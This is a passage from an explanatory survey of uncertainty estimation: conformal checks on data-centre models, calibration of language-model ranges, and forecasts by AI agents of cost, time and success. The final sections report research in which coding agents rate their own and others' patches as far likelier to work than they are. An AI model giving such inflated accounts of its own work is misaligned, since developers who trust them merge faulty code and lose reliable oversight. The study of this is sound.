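| Quartz, Topaz | Opal | 11.8% | 3.4 |
| Quartz, Topaz | Amber | 56.0% | 15.0 |

The Bayesian network was slightly less accurate on the known servers than any of the six ordinary models, and its predictions for Amber were useless too. But its uncertainty was thirteen times as high on Amber as on the known servers. The second round of training is the more informative test because Jade and Opal were also new to that network, yet its errors on them rose only a little and its uncertainty stayed low. If uncertainty were high for every new server, the designer would have to go back to the simulator each time, and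 the network would save no work.

The evidence is still limited. All the large failures come from one type of server, and the figures are averages for each type, so they do not show whether the uncertainty identifies the bad predictions within a type. The two Django tasks have the same gap. Uncertainty also does not track error perfectly across types, since Opal had nearly twice Jade's uncertainty and a slightly lower error.

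When a prediction is too uncertain, the designer can run the simulator or drop the design. The simulator runs only after the check rejects a prediction, because running it for every design would waste hours of computing. Dropping the design takes less computing but could distort the search. The rejected designs are the ones least like existing servers, so a team that always drops them may keep producing designs similar to its existing servers.

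### A threshold in gigabytes per second

The designer also chooses the threshold, which is easier because the uncertainty is in the same unit as the prediction. Suppose a planned server can carry 200 GB per second and the model predicts a need of 185. The spare 15 GB per second is ample if the uncertainty is 1.2, but if it is 15.6 and the errors follow a bell curve of that width, the server has roughly a one-in-six chance of being short of bandwidth. A designer sorting through hundreds of early ideas might accept an uncertainty of 10, while one about to order hardware might insist on 2. Both are informally applying the cost-based threshold, since they know what a shortfall would cost.

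A distance from the training data is much harder to interpret. Few engineers could say whether a distance of 7.3 in a space with dozens of dimensions is too large. Gohil and colleagues therefore set their distance thresholds by a rule of thumb, flagging any input farther from the centre of the training data than 90% of the training cases. This rule does not depend on how serious an error would be, and it would flag a tenth of the training data.

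Giving the uncertainty in a familiar unit does not make it accurate. The standard deviation measures how far the network's runs differ from each other, and they can all be wrong together, as in an ensemble. In the earlier letter, however, Gohil and colleagues interpret an uncertainty of 1 as a prediction that is off by 1 GB per second in either direction. Checking this interpretation would mean comparing the uncertainty with actual errors in GB per second, but both papers give the errors only as percentages. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) similarly notes that low uncertainty need not mean low risk. PAGER, its method for detecting failures in models that predict numbers, therefore combines uncertainty with a second score.

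A fixed threshold on uncertainty also ignores how close the prediction is to a limit. If the predicted need were 100 GB per second, an uncertainty of 15.6 would hardly matter for a server that can carry 200. *Threshold-Aware Conformal Routing* (2026) accounts for closeness to the limit when using surrogates, fast models that stand in for a simulator. Its method is trained to give narrow ranges near the engineering limit, where they can settle the decision, and is allowed to give wider ones elsewhere. At the same coverage target, it sent 14% to 75% fewer cases to the full simulator than standard conformal prediction did. An ensemble designed to estimate uncertainty sent more cases to the simulator, so a good estimate of uncertainty is not necessarily the best guide to when a simulation is worth running.

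### When the load outgrows the training data

The second tool, Sinan, manages applications made up of many small services. Every second, it predicts how long the slowest responses would take under various processor allocations and how likely delays would be a few seconds later, then picks an allocation. Allocating too few processors is dangerous because queues build up before anyone notices and drain slowly. Gohil and colleagues ran Sinan with a social network application on seven machines and added 50 simulated users every two minutes. Its training data stopped at 150 users. Up to that point it had almost no service violations (responses slower than the promised limit), but the rate reached 5% at 200 users and more than 22% at 450. With more users, each request for a timeline returned more posts and took longer, a pattern missing from the training data.

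The team treated Sinan's model as fixed, so they needed a check that could be added from outside. They used a form of conformal prediction that gives more weight to calibration cases near the new input. It works as follows:

1. For each of 3,850 calibration cases, record the error, which is the gap between the predicted and the actual response time.
2. For a new input, give each case a weight of e^(−d), where d is its distance from the new input.
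3. Find the error q below which 90% of the total weight lies.
4. Report the range from the prediction minus q to the prediction plus q.

Suppose there are ten calibration cases, nine at light load with errors of up to 3 ms and one at heavy load with an error of 12 ms. If a new input is at distance 0 from the light cases and 3 from the heavy one, the light cases have over 99% of the weight and q is 3 ms. If the distances are reversed, each light case has a weight of only 0.05 and the nine together have 31% of the total, so q is 12 ms. For a predicted response time of 60 ms, the first range is 6 ms wide, or 10% of the prediction, and the second is 24 ms, or 40%.

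The tool rejects a prediction when this percentage exceeds 15%. Gohil and colleagues equate this threshold to about 5 ms of uncertainty in their paper and to an interval of about 10 ms in their conference slides. The two figures agree if the interval extends 5 ms each way. An engineer who knows how much delay users will tolerate can adjust the threshold. In tests of thresholds from 5% to 25%, higher thresholds led to fewer fallbacks and more violations under the unfamiliar load.

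Leaving the allocation unchanged while the load rises would itself cause violations, so the system cannot simply stop when it rejects a prediction. It falls back on a rule-based autoscaler that follows Amazon's recommended settings. The autoscaler adds 10% more processors when the current ones are between 60% and 70% busy, adds 30% more when they are busier than that, and removes some when they are less than 40% busy. These rules take so little computation that the autoscaler can run in parallel with Sinan every second, so its answer is ready whenever the check rejects a prediction, and the check adds no delay.

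| Method | Service violations | Processors allocated |
|---|---|---|
| Sinan alone | Near zero up to 150 users, over 22% at 450 | Baseline |
| Sinan with a distance check | Fewer than Sinan alone | Similar |
| Sinan with the conformal range | 2–11% fewer | Similar or lower |
| Bayesian network in place of Sinan's model | 4–16% fewer | Similar or lower |
| A more cautious autoscaler alone | Fewest | Up to three times as many |

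If these reductions are percentage points and the largest came at the heaviest loads, the conformal range removed roughly half of Sinan's violations at those loads. The Bayesian network did better, but using it means replacing Sinan's model, and it needs 760 MB of memory, whereas the conformal check stores a few kilobytes. The cautious autoscaler shows how many resources it takes to avoid nearly all violations without a model.

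### What happens to the coverage guarantee

Gohil and colleagues write that conformal prediction guarantees coverage "regardless of the model or data distribution". As with the kitchen robot, the guarantee holds only if new cases follow the same pattern as the calibration cases. In the cluster test, the load reaches up to three times the training maximum, so the guarantee does not hold in the conditions the check is meant to handle.

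Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage such a change can cost. If calibration case i has weight w_i, then

lost coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i),

where d_i runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the statistical pattern of the whole data set changes when case i and the new case trade places. If all 3,850 cases have a weight of 1 and a d_i of 0.2, coverage could fall from 90% to 70%. If the new load is nothing like the old one, each d_i is close to 1 and the formula rules nothing out. Barber and colleagues also tested this on records of electricity use in Australia. As usage drifted, the coverage of standard conformal ranges fell far below 90% for a long stretch, while a version that gave recent cases more weight stayed close to the target.

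This result does not apply to the cluster manager's ranges, because it requires weights fixed in advance and the cluster manager computes its weights from each new input. There is no general fix either. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no coverage guarantee can hold for arbitrary new data, and that estimating the change in the data well enough to use this kind of bound directly is impractical.

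Weighting by distance can break the guarantee even when the data do not change. *Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) gives an example that also applies to a data centre. Suppose the model predicts one routine workload perfectly and twenty rare ones badly. Each rare workload is close to the routine one but far from the other rare ones. When a rare workload arrives, 90% of the nearby weight belongs to routine cases with no error, so the range has zero width and misses the true value. With suitable frequencies, a nominal 90% range covers only 31% of all cases. *Conformal prediction with local weights* (Hore and Barber, 2023) confirms that the simple method can lose even its average coverage. Guan's correction adjusts the percentile, while Hore and Barber's adds some randomness.

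A program that follows the algorithm printed by Gohil and colleagues could also accept a prediction for an input unlike anything in the calibration data. The algorithm omits a step in Guan's method, which counts the new case among the weighted cases and gives it an infinitely large error because its real error is unknown. In the example with ten calibration cases, moving the new input to a distance of 20 from the light cases and 23 from the heavy one makes all the weights tiny but keeps their ratios the same, so the range is still only 3 ms each way. With Guan's extra term, the new case's own weight of 1 would far exceed the others, so the range would become infinite and the autoscaler would take over.

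In the cluster test, the conformal range is best seen as an alarm that reduced violations but offered no guarantee. Gohil and colleagues counted the violations but did not measure how often the ranges contained the true response time at heavy load.

Sanad, Sikal and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Driven Confidence Estimation for OOD-Resilient Runtime Prediction*, did make this kind of measurement for a different tool, a model that forecasts how many instructions a processor will execute per second. When they left one program at a time out of the training data, the average error was 0.9%, but individual errors reached about 26%. Their method, LEX, sorts the training inputs into 32 clusters and sets each cluster's error bound at the level that 90% of its cases stay below. A new input gets the bound of the cluster it most probably belongs to. On unseen programs, the bounds contained about 94% of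 the errors and were about 17% tighter than a single margin for all inputs. This is encouraging, but the test programs shared much of their behaviour, and one cluster contained parts of every program. An input far from all the clusters would still get one cluster's bound.

### A few microseconds to decide

The third tool, Heimdall, directs read requests to a pair of solid-state drives that hold the same data. These drives sometimes stall while reorganising their memory. For each request, a small neural network predicts whether the intended drive will respond quickly or slowly. If the prediction is "slow", Heimdall sends the request to the other drive. A typical request takes about 100 microseconds, so a check that takes longer than that isn't worth running.

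In tests by Gohil and colleagues, a Bayesian network needed 238 microseconds for one prediction. The conformal method took about 500 microseconds with 1,000 calibration cases, because it has to measure the distance to each of them. Reducing the calibration set to about 100 cases made the method faster, but it then flagged 99.84% of requests as uncertain. Gohil and colleagues don't explain why, but Guan's extra term may be the cause, if the program included it after all. With that term and a 90% target, the range stays finite only if the calibration weights add up to at least 9, which requires an average weight of 0.09 for 100 cases but only 0.009 for 1,000.

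That left a simple distance, which took 7 microseconds. The program stores only the centre of the training data and flags a request that lies beyond the 90th percentile of the training distances. It then sends the request to both drives, uses the first reply and cancels the other request, a technique called hedging. The team tried straight-line distance and Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how the features vary together. Compared with Heimdall alone, straight-line distance cut the average delay by 12% and the delay at the 99.9th percentile (the slowest request in a thousand) by 56%. Mahalanobis distance cut them by 18% and 57%. Gohil and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it flagged only 5.22% of requests, against 17.25% for Mahalanobis distance, and so creates far fewer duplicate requests.

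These gains don't show that the check finds wrong predictions, because duplicating requests can shorten delays whichever ones the tool picks, and the comparison did not include a version that duplicates a random 5%. Bogdan (2026), in *Predicting, Fast and Slow*, tested the check directly by rebuilding Heimdall and recording its error on every read across 57 traces of disk activity. Nine measures of uncertainty, including both distances, distinguished wrong predictions from right ones about as well as chance (median AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.52). Predictions flagged by straight-line distance were wrong only about 4 percentage points more often than the rest, on traces where a median of 42% of predictions were wrong.

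The reason seems to be that most of Heimdall's errors come from a bias toward predicting "slow". It predicted "slow" for a median of 52% of reads when only 30% were slow, and false "slow" predictions made up 73% of its errors. Many of these errors occur on ordinary inputs, so a measure of how unusual an input is will miss them. A running count of how often recent reads were slow, which ignores the current request, did better than all nine measures, with an AUROC of 0.60.

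Bogdan's alternative is a table of 4,096 entries, one for each combination of request size, amount of data waiting, age of the oldest waiting request, and whether the drive has just been quiet. Each entry starts at 0.5. After a read in its category, it moves 1/64 of the way towards 1 if the read was slow or towards 0 if it was fast, so 64 fast reads in a row take it down to about 0.18. The table reached a median AUROC of 0.68 at finding Heimdall's errors. It took 21 billionths of a second per decision, about as long as straight-line distance in the same test, so distance was not the only method fast enough.

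In Bogdan's tests, the better of the two distances also cut the 99.9th-percentile delay by less, 3% to 24% rather than 56–57%, and Bogdan could not tell whether the drives, the traces or the training explained the difference. The table did only slightly better than chance when Bogdan counted errors by the labels Heimdall was trained on, which mark whole stretches of time as slow, and its advantage did not carry over cleanly to two other tools. Both distances stayed at chance level under either definition of an error.

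### Paying for the fallback

A fallback that runs too often cancels the benefit of the fast model. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) describes a surrogate for physics simulations and a simple check on its forecasts. The program makes each forecast twice, once in a single long step and once in two half steps, and sends the cases where the results differ most to the exact solver. On two of the problems, the surrogate alone was up to 25 and up to 70 times as fast as the solver. In one setting, the solver handles a quarter of the cases. If those cases take the solver an average amount of time, the whole system can't be more than four times as fast as the solver alone, however fast the surrogate is.

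Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, report a case with no gain. They used a surrogate to replace a part of an astrophysics simulation that took 16.9% of the running time, so even an instant surrogate could have made the program only 1.2 times as fast. The simulation also drifted out of the surrogate's training range as it ran. A check that works properly will then keep calling the original solver, so the surrogate saves no time.

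A hierarchy of models can reduce the time spent on predictions. Zarkos, Stojkovic and colleagues, in *The Case for Uncertainty-Governed Predictor Hierarchies in ML for Systems*, returned to the cluster manager and trained a decision tree to imitate the Bayesian network. The tree takes 0.27 ms per prediction and the network 31 ms, which limits the network to about 32 candidate allocations a second. Every decision starts with the tree, goes to the network if the tree's input is too far from the training data, and goes to the autoscaler if the network's prediction is also too uncertain. The tree made between 87% and 96% of the decisions. Violations stayed within 0.5% of the network's, and the system allocated at most 5% more processors than the network did. With only the autoscaler as a fallback, the tree led to more violations and used more processors than the network.

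*Deoxys* (2024) describes a tool, used in a working cloud service, that chooses how to deal with faulty machines by estimating how much better one remedy would be than another. It falls back to the older policy only if the estimated difference is close to zero and its range is wide, since a wide range matters less when one remedy is clearly better. About 2.3% of requests meet both conditions. In a live comparison, the group with this fallback had similar downtime and an 18.1% lower score on AIR, a measure of how often customers' virtual machines are interrupted. That is a large effect for so few requests, so either those requests caused far more than their share of interruptions or other differences between the groups contributed.

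## Cost, time and quantity estimates: ranges that are too narrow

The data-centre tools calculated their ranges from past errors or repeated runs. A language model that estimates a budget or a finishing date usually writes the range the same way it writes the rest of its answer, and nothing ensures that the range matches the model's real errors. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Checking this requires collecting many estimates with known outcomes and counting how many of the ranges contain the true value. If only 65 of 100 do, the ranges are too narrow, while 87 would be consistent with 90%. Ten past projects are too few for this check, because even a well-calibrated estimator would miss three or more of them about 7% of the time.

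Counting hits is not enough, because a tool could pass by giving absurdly wide ranges. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, penalises both width and misses:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the true value.

The distance is zero if the true value is inside the range, and α is the share of misses allowed. For a 90% range, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Lower scores are better.

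Suppose a tool estimates that copying the customer database will take 150 to 210 minutes. If the copying takes 200 minutes, the score is the width of the range, 60. If it takes 225, which is 15 minutes past the upper end, the score is 60 + 20 × 15 = 360. A range of 140 to 240 would have scored 100 in both cases. Raising the upper end by a minute always adds 1 to the score, but removes 20 when the copying runs past the new end. This lowers the average score as long as the chance of running past it is more than one in twenty. The same is true at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 5% on each side, and a tool can't improve its average score by reporting a narrower or wider range than its own probabilities imply.

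### Ranges for rough quantities

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested three language models on 1,000 Fermi questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition. Fermi questions ask for the rough size of something, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). The team used half of the questions to fit corrections and the other half to test them. Each model had to give two whole numbers, L and U, so that the range from 10^L to 10^U would contain the answer with a stated probability. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, which the paper lists as Grok-3-mini in one place and Grok-4-fast in another.

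The 99% ranges contained the correct answer only about 65% of the time on average. Prompting for a higher confidence level made almost no difference. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the correct answer 63% of the time when prompted for 90% confidence, 59% for 95%, and 64% for 99%.

Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" theory, in which a model has a full spread of plausible answers but bases each answer on a random slice containing a fraction β of the total probability. A 99% range for the slice then covers only 0.99 × β of the full spread. If β is 0.65, coverage should be about 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels. GPT-4o-mini's coverage roughly matched these figures, given a sampling error of about two points at each level. But the results would look much the same if the model wrote ranges of its usual width whatever level was requested.

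The theory also suggests correcting the narrow ranges by asking the same question many times and building a 90% range from the 5th percentile of the lower ends to the 95th percentile of the upper ends. The paper proves that this recovers the right range for any β if the theory is true, but reports no experiment with it. The method would not help if the model's full spread were wrong.

The correction that the team did test is a form of conformal prediction, the method behind the kitchen robot's questions. Here the score for each of the 500 fitting questions is how far the answer lies outside the model's range, in powers of ten, with a negative number if it lies inside. The program moves both ends of every new range outwards by the resulting threshold. Coverage came close to the stated level for all three models, and the average interval score fell:

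| Stated level | Score of the models' own ranges | Score after correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The paper's abstract gives the last reduction as 54%, which is the figure for GPT-4o-mini alone.

The corrected ranges may still be of little use. The scores are in powers of ten, so an average of 119 with 99% coverage means the ranges span dozens of powers of ten, the rare misses are off by dozens, or both. The paper doesn't separate these two effects. The correction also widens every range by the same amount, however hard the question is.

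These were small models, and larger ones do better. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numbers that later appeared in the news, and let them search older articles first. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, with 79.1% of its ranges containing the true number. GPT-5.4 reached 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. Newer models mostly did better than older ones from the same company, so the shortfall may have shrunk since. The models also tended to give wider ranges where their estimates were worse, so the width of a range carried some information. But coverage fell as the numbers grew, from above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10 to below 65% on answers over 100,000, which is where many project budgets lie.

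### Buildings and software tasks

Studies of project estimates rarely test ranges. *CEQuest* (2025), a set of questions about construction drawings and estimating, scored five models only on accuracy and speed. One exception is *An Agentic AI and LLM-Based Framework for Probabilistic Cost Estimation* by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), which describes a system that calculates a range by simulation instead of asking the model for one. Agents running on GPT-4 Turbo collect quantities and prices from a building's files and choose a probability distribution for each uncertain cost. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value for each cost, and the spread of the totals gives the range.

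On three real structures, the system took 4.2 minutes, against 18.5 to 68 minutes for three other methods. Its 90% ranges contained the actual value 86% of the time. That is close to the target, but three structures have only three final costs, so the 86% must come from counting smaller items or repeated runs. These share the same buildings and source files, so they are weak evidence of how the ranges would perform on a fourth building.

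Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate how long people would take to complete over 1,000 programming tasks with tracked completion times, and compared its estimates with the developers' own. Claude had only each task's title and description, while the developers knew the code. Claude ranked the tasks almost as well as the developers did, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against 0.50. The gap was wider for the correlation on log times, which also reflects the size of errors (0.46 against 0.67). Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, so it would underestimate the total time for a plan made up mostly of long tasks. Giving Claude ten worked examples changed little. The test covered only single-number estimates, not ranges.

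### Agents' forecasts of their own work

AI agents tend to overestimate how long they will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, gave models 68 short tasks and found that the median estimate was 6.1 times the actual duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. This is probably because models are trained on a lot of text about how long people take but have no access to their own speed.

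Newer agents forecast their running times more accurately. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) compared forecasts with actual running times on 222 tasks, from exam questions to automated research. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 2.9 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 3.8 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's forecasts were about three times too high on average, so dividing them by three would remove much of the error. The other two models were biased by average factors of only 1.3 and 1.4. Most of their error varied from task to task, and no fixed correction can remove that. A range could have expressed this variation, but the agents in both studies of running time had to give single numbers.

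Forecasts of computing cost, by contrast, tend to be too low. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models predict how many tokens they would use on 500 real software problems. The best correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. An agent may therefore overestimate how long a job will take and underestimate what it will cost. Even a perfect forecaster would need to give a range, because a model's most expensive run on a problem cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest. This study did not test ranges either.

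*BAGEN*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), tested how well five models estimated the resources they still needed during a task. After each step, the models gave a low and a high figure or declared the task impossible. On software problems that the agent went on to solve, between 6.5% (Qwen3 235B) and 44.3% (GPT-5.2 Instant) of the ranges contained the true figure. In a simulated warehouse business, where the ranges covered money, weeks and storage space, between 17.3% and 50.2% did. These rates were not measured against a stated confidence level, such as 90%, so they don't show how far the models fell short of one. When the ranges missed, they were more often too low than too high, for every model on every type of task. For the warehouse's spending, extending the average so far was often as accurate as the midpoint of the model's range.

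Training improved coverage but made the forecasts less precise. The team trained a small model to forecast its token use on a box-pushing puzzle with a limit of 2,500 tokens. When the training targets were narrow ranges, the model's ranges contained the actual token use 26% of the time. Widening the targets to 1,000 tokens raised this to over 90%, but the midpoints were typically off by 170%.

A trial run seems to help more than any of this. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) predicted the cost of a coding task from four other tasks, with a median error of 161%. One trial run of the new task, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%, and ten runs cut it to 25%. The trial run has the same role as the trial copy in the database example. The paper also proposes a simple one-sided range called a budget multiplier, the factor that raises predictions enough to cover the true cost in 90% of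 cases. This is more useful than the median error to someone who has to approve a budget.

### Adding up ten tasks

A project plan needs a range for the total as well as for each task. Suppose a project has ten tasks, done one after another. Each takes between 8 and 18 days, with the probability rising in a straight line to a peak at 10 days and then falling in a straight line. The 90% range for one task is 9 to 16 days. The average is 12 days, because a task can take up to 8 days longer than the most likely time but can finish at most 2 days sooner.

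Adding up the most likely durations of the ten tasks gives 100 days, but the average total is 120. Each task takes 10 days or less only a fifth of the time, and the tasks must average 10 days for the project to finish in 100. Adding up the most likely durations therefore leaves out two days of expected delay per task, and a planner can't see this omission from the total alone.

How wide the range for the total should be depends on whether the tasks run late together. If s is the standard deviation of one task (here 2.16 days), n the number of tasks and r the correlation between any two of them, then

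standard deviation of the total = s × √(n + n(n − 1)r).

If the errors are independent, r is 0 and the result is 6.8 days, because some tasks run late and others early, so much of the error cancels. If the same short-staffed team does all the work, the correlation might be 0.3, and the result is then 13.1 days. In the extreme case, every task runs late or early to exactly the same degree and nothing cancels. The first two rows below are calculated as if the total followed a bell curve.

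| Errors in the ten tasks | 90% range for the total | Chance of 100 days or less | Chance of more than 135 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 109–131 days | Under 1% | Under 2% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 98–142 days | About 6% | About 13% |
| Identical | 90–160 days | 20% | 25% |

A manager who promises the client 135 days is almost certain to finish in time in the first case, but will miss the deadline one time in four in the last. Each task has the same range in all three cases, so the manager can't tell from the ten ranges alone how risky the promise is.

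When one AI model supplies all ten estimates and tends to guess too low, it will do so on most of the tasks. If every task takes 20% longer than the model's figures imply, the average total is 144 days, well above the range of 109 to 131 calculated as if the errors were independent. A simulation that draws each task separately also leaves out this correlation unless someone builds it in. Wu and colleagues describe a related problem in construction, where simulations often omit the link between cost and schedule and so misjudge the risk.

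### Showing a range so that people use it

Asked about Montreal's population in 2027, GPT-5.1 gave a "point forecast" of 4.76 million and, below it, a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million. This format is poor for a plan because the single number comes first and is easy to copy, and because "plausible" has no stated probability, so nobody can check later whether the ranges were well calibrated. Leaving out the probability also seems to make the ranges worse. When Qin and Andriushchenko removed the 90% probability level from the prompt, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell from 75% to 68%.

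For the ten-task project with a correlation of 0.3, a better display would begin with "98 to 142 days, 90% range" and leave out the midpoint. It should show the tool's record on similar work next to the range, for example "65 of the last 100 such ranges contained the actual time", so that the reader can see this one is probably too narrow. If the record is long enough, the tool should widen the range before showing it.

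When a plan has room for only one number, the tool should choose it by comparing the cost of finishing late with the cost of reserving too much time. If each day of delay costs $4,500 and each unused day costs $500, the cheapest duration to plan for is the one with a 4,500 / (4,500 + 500) = 90% chance of being met, which is 137 days. The entry should read "137 days (90% chance of finishing by then)", with the probability in the same field as the number so that anyone who copies one also copies the other.

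## Coding agents that predict whether their work will succeed

A coding agent is a language model that works through a software task by itself, reading files, running commands and editing code until it has a patch (a set of changes to the code). A developer who hands over a task wants to know how long it will probably take, what it will probably cost, and how likely the patch is to work. That last probability helps the developer decide whether to give the agent the task, whether to stop it halfway, and whether to merge the patch (add it to the project's main code) without reading it.

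Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected estimates of this probability before, during and after the work. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files, and gave them to GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. One agent did the work, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, the second agent saw only the task description and the existing code. During the work it saw the first agent's steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In a further version, which this section calls bug-finding review, it had to search the patch for faults before giving a number. It could read and search files but couldn't run code, since running the tests would have revealed the result.

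| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Stated before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Stated after, standard review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Stated after, bug-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, standard review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

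With 100 tasks, sampling error could move the actual success rates by about nine points either way, far too little to explain the overconfidence of 34 to 55 points after a standard review. The errors were also lopsided, since across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failing tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

The AUROC values are much less certain. For GPT, the 95% interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 for predictions made before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 for those made after it. Gemini solved only 22 tasks, so there are few successes to rank against the failures. The results are enough to conclude that all these scores separated good patches from bad ones weakly, but not that any one method beat another.

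### A plausible patch is reassuring

For all three models, the standard review of a finished patch was slightly worse at telling successes from failures than the estimate made before any code was written. Each difference is well within the noise, but the direction is surprising because the review drew on strictly more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reasonable-looking patch anchors the review, which then neglects what makes the task hard.

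One example is a task to add support for a new dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success. It said the main risk was that, without an outside reference, it would be hard to know the browser engine's exact name for the setting. After the patch was ready, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. Reading the patch could not show whether it used the right name, so the increase had little to do with the risk the agent had identified.

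Using a model from another company to review patches may not fix overconfidence. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini both overestimated how likely patches were to succeed, whether the patches were their own or the other model's. GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models rated GPT's patches higher, so they did not consistently favour their own work.

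### Doubt that grows whatever happens

The agents' confidence mostly fell as they worked. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. That last estimate was ten points below the actual success rate. GPT's average estimates at the same points were 67%, 63% and 47%. A developer watching a run might take the falling number as a warning and stop the agent.

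Stopping a run because the agent's confidence has fallen would usually be a mistake, because confidence fell about as much in the runs that succeeded. Kaddour and colleagues call this "cold feet". The average estimates for successful and failing runs stayed within five points of each other throughout, so the decline mainly reflected how far the agent had got. For Claude, the drop was a little larger in successful runs (46 points, against 38 in failing ones), and a rule that stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped slightly too many successful ones. Gemini may be an exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, though the size of its drop in confidence did not significantly predict the outcome.

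The falling estimates also show that calibration can improve by accident. GPT's overconfidence shrank from 32 points to 12 between the first check and the last, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, barely better than chance. Confidence that starts too high and drifts down will get closer to the true success rate for a while, even if the agent has learned nothing about its own run.

### Does looking for bugs add information?

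Bug-finding review had the lowest ECE for every model. Its ECE was 0.30 for GPT and 0.24 for Claude, compared with 0.42 and 0.37 for standard review. The instruction to look for faults might lower every estimate by a similar amount, which would improve calibration whenever the estimates are too high but would not change their order. Or it might lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, which would improve discrimination between them.

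Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop on successful and failing tasks to see whether the prompt added real information or only lowered the estimates overall. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the prompt only lowered them overall. Platt scaling, which fits a curve to past results, was far better at correcting the estimates and brought the ECE of the standard review down to 0.01. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the prompt added real information for both models, but with samples this small they could still be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

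The recalibrated estimates are less useful than an ECE of 0.01 suggests. Because the AUROC is only 0.58, the fitted curve must give most patches a probability near 35%, much like the tool that printed 60% beside every plan. This is still an improvement on the raw estimates. A team that knew its agent's overall success rate would have done better to print that figure beside every patch than to use the agent's raw estimates. Doing so would give Brier scores of about 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude, while the best scores from any of the study's methods, including combinations of the estimates from before and after the work, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

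When bug-finding works, it does so by following the code further than standard review. One task from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, required a new identifier to appear in search results. The patch added the identifier to the list of fields the program fetches. The standard reviewer saw that the new line matched its neighbours and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer also checked the function that prepares the output, noticed that it would drop the new field, and gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. Bug-finding averaged 23.4 steps and $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for standard review. The extra 29 cents is trivial next to the cost of an engineer's time, so bug-finding is probably worth paying for with Claude and Gemini. With GPT, on this evidence, a fitted curve would provide the same benefit for free.

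Bug-finding review also reduced misleading agreement among the models. In predictions made before the work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With bug-finding review, they agreed in 44% of cases, and 38% of the shared predictions were right. Agreement among models is therefore poor evidence when they all tend to overestimate success.

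### Merging patches without review

Suppose a team merges every patch rated 70% or higher and sends the rest to an engineer. Averaged over the three models, 28 of every 100 patches work and 72 don't. Standard review rated 72% of the failing patches at 70% or higher, so the team would merge about 52 faulty patches. The paper doesn't give the matching figure for working patches, but even if all 28 were merged, 52 of the 80 merged patches, or 65%, would be faulty. Merging all 100 patches would make that share 72%, so the filter lowers it by at most 7 percentage points.

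Bug-finding review lowers the share of failing patches that are above the threshold to 45%, or about 32 patches. At best, 28 of 60 merged patches then work, so just over half are still faulty.

By the cost rule from the database example, skipping the review at a success rate of 35% is worthwhile only if a bad merge costs less than about one and a half times as much as a review. With bug-finding, the limit rises to just under twice the cost of a review. A throwaway script might meet that condition, but a payment system would not. Raising the threshold would not solve the problem for Gemini, because even its patches with estimates near 100% worked only about 20% of the time. After Platt scaling, hardly any of GPT's patches would reach 70%, so the engineer would read nearly all of them, which is appropriate for an agent that fails two times in three.

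These figures are for merging patches based on the confidence score alone. The reviewers in the study had no tests to help them, but most teams run their own tests before merging, which would catch some of the faulty patches.

### Models released since

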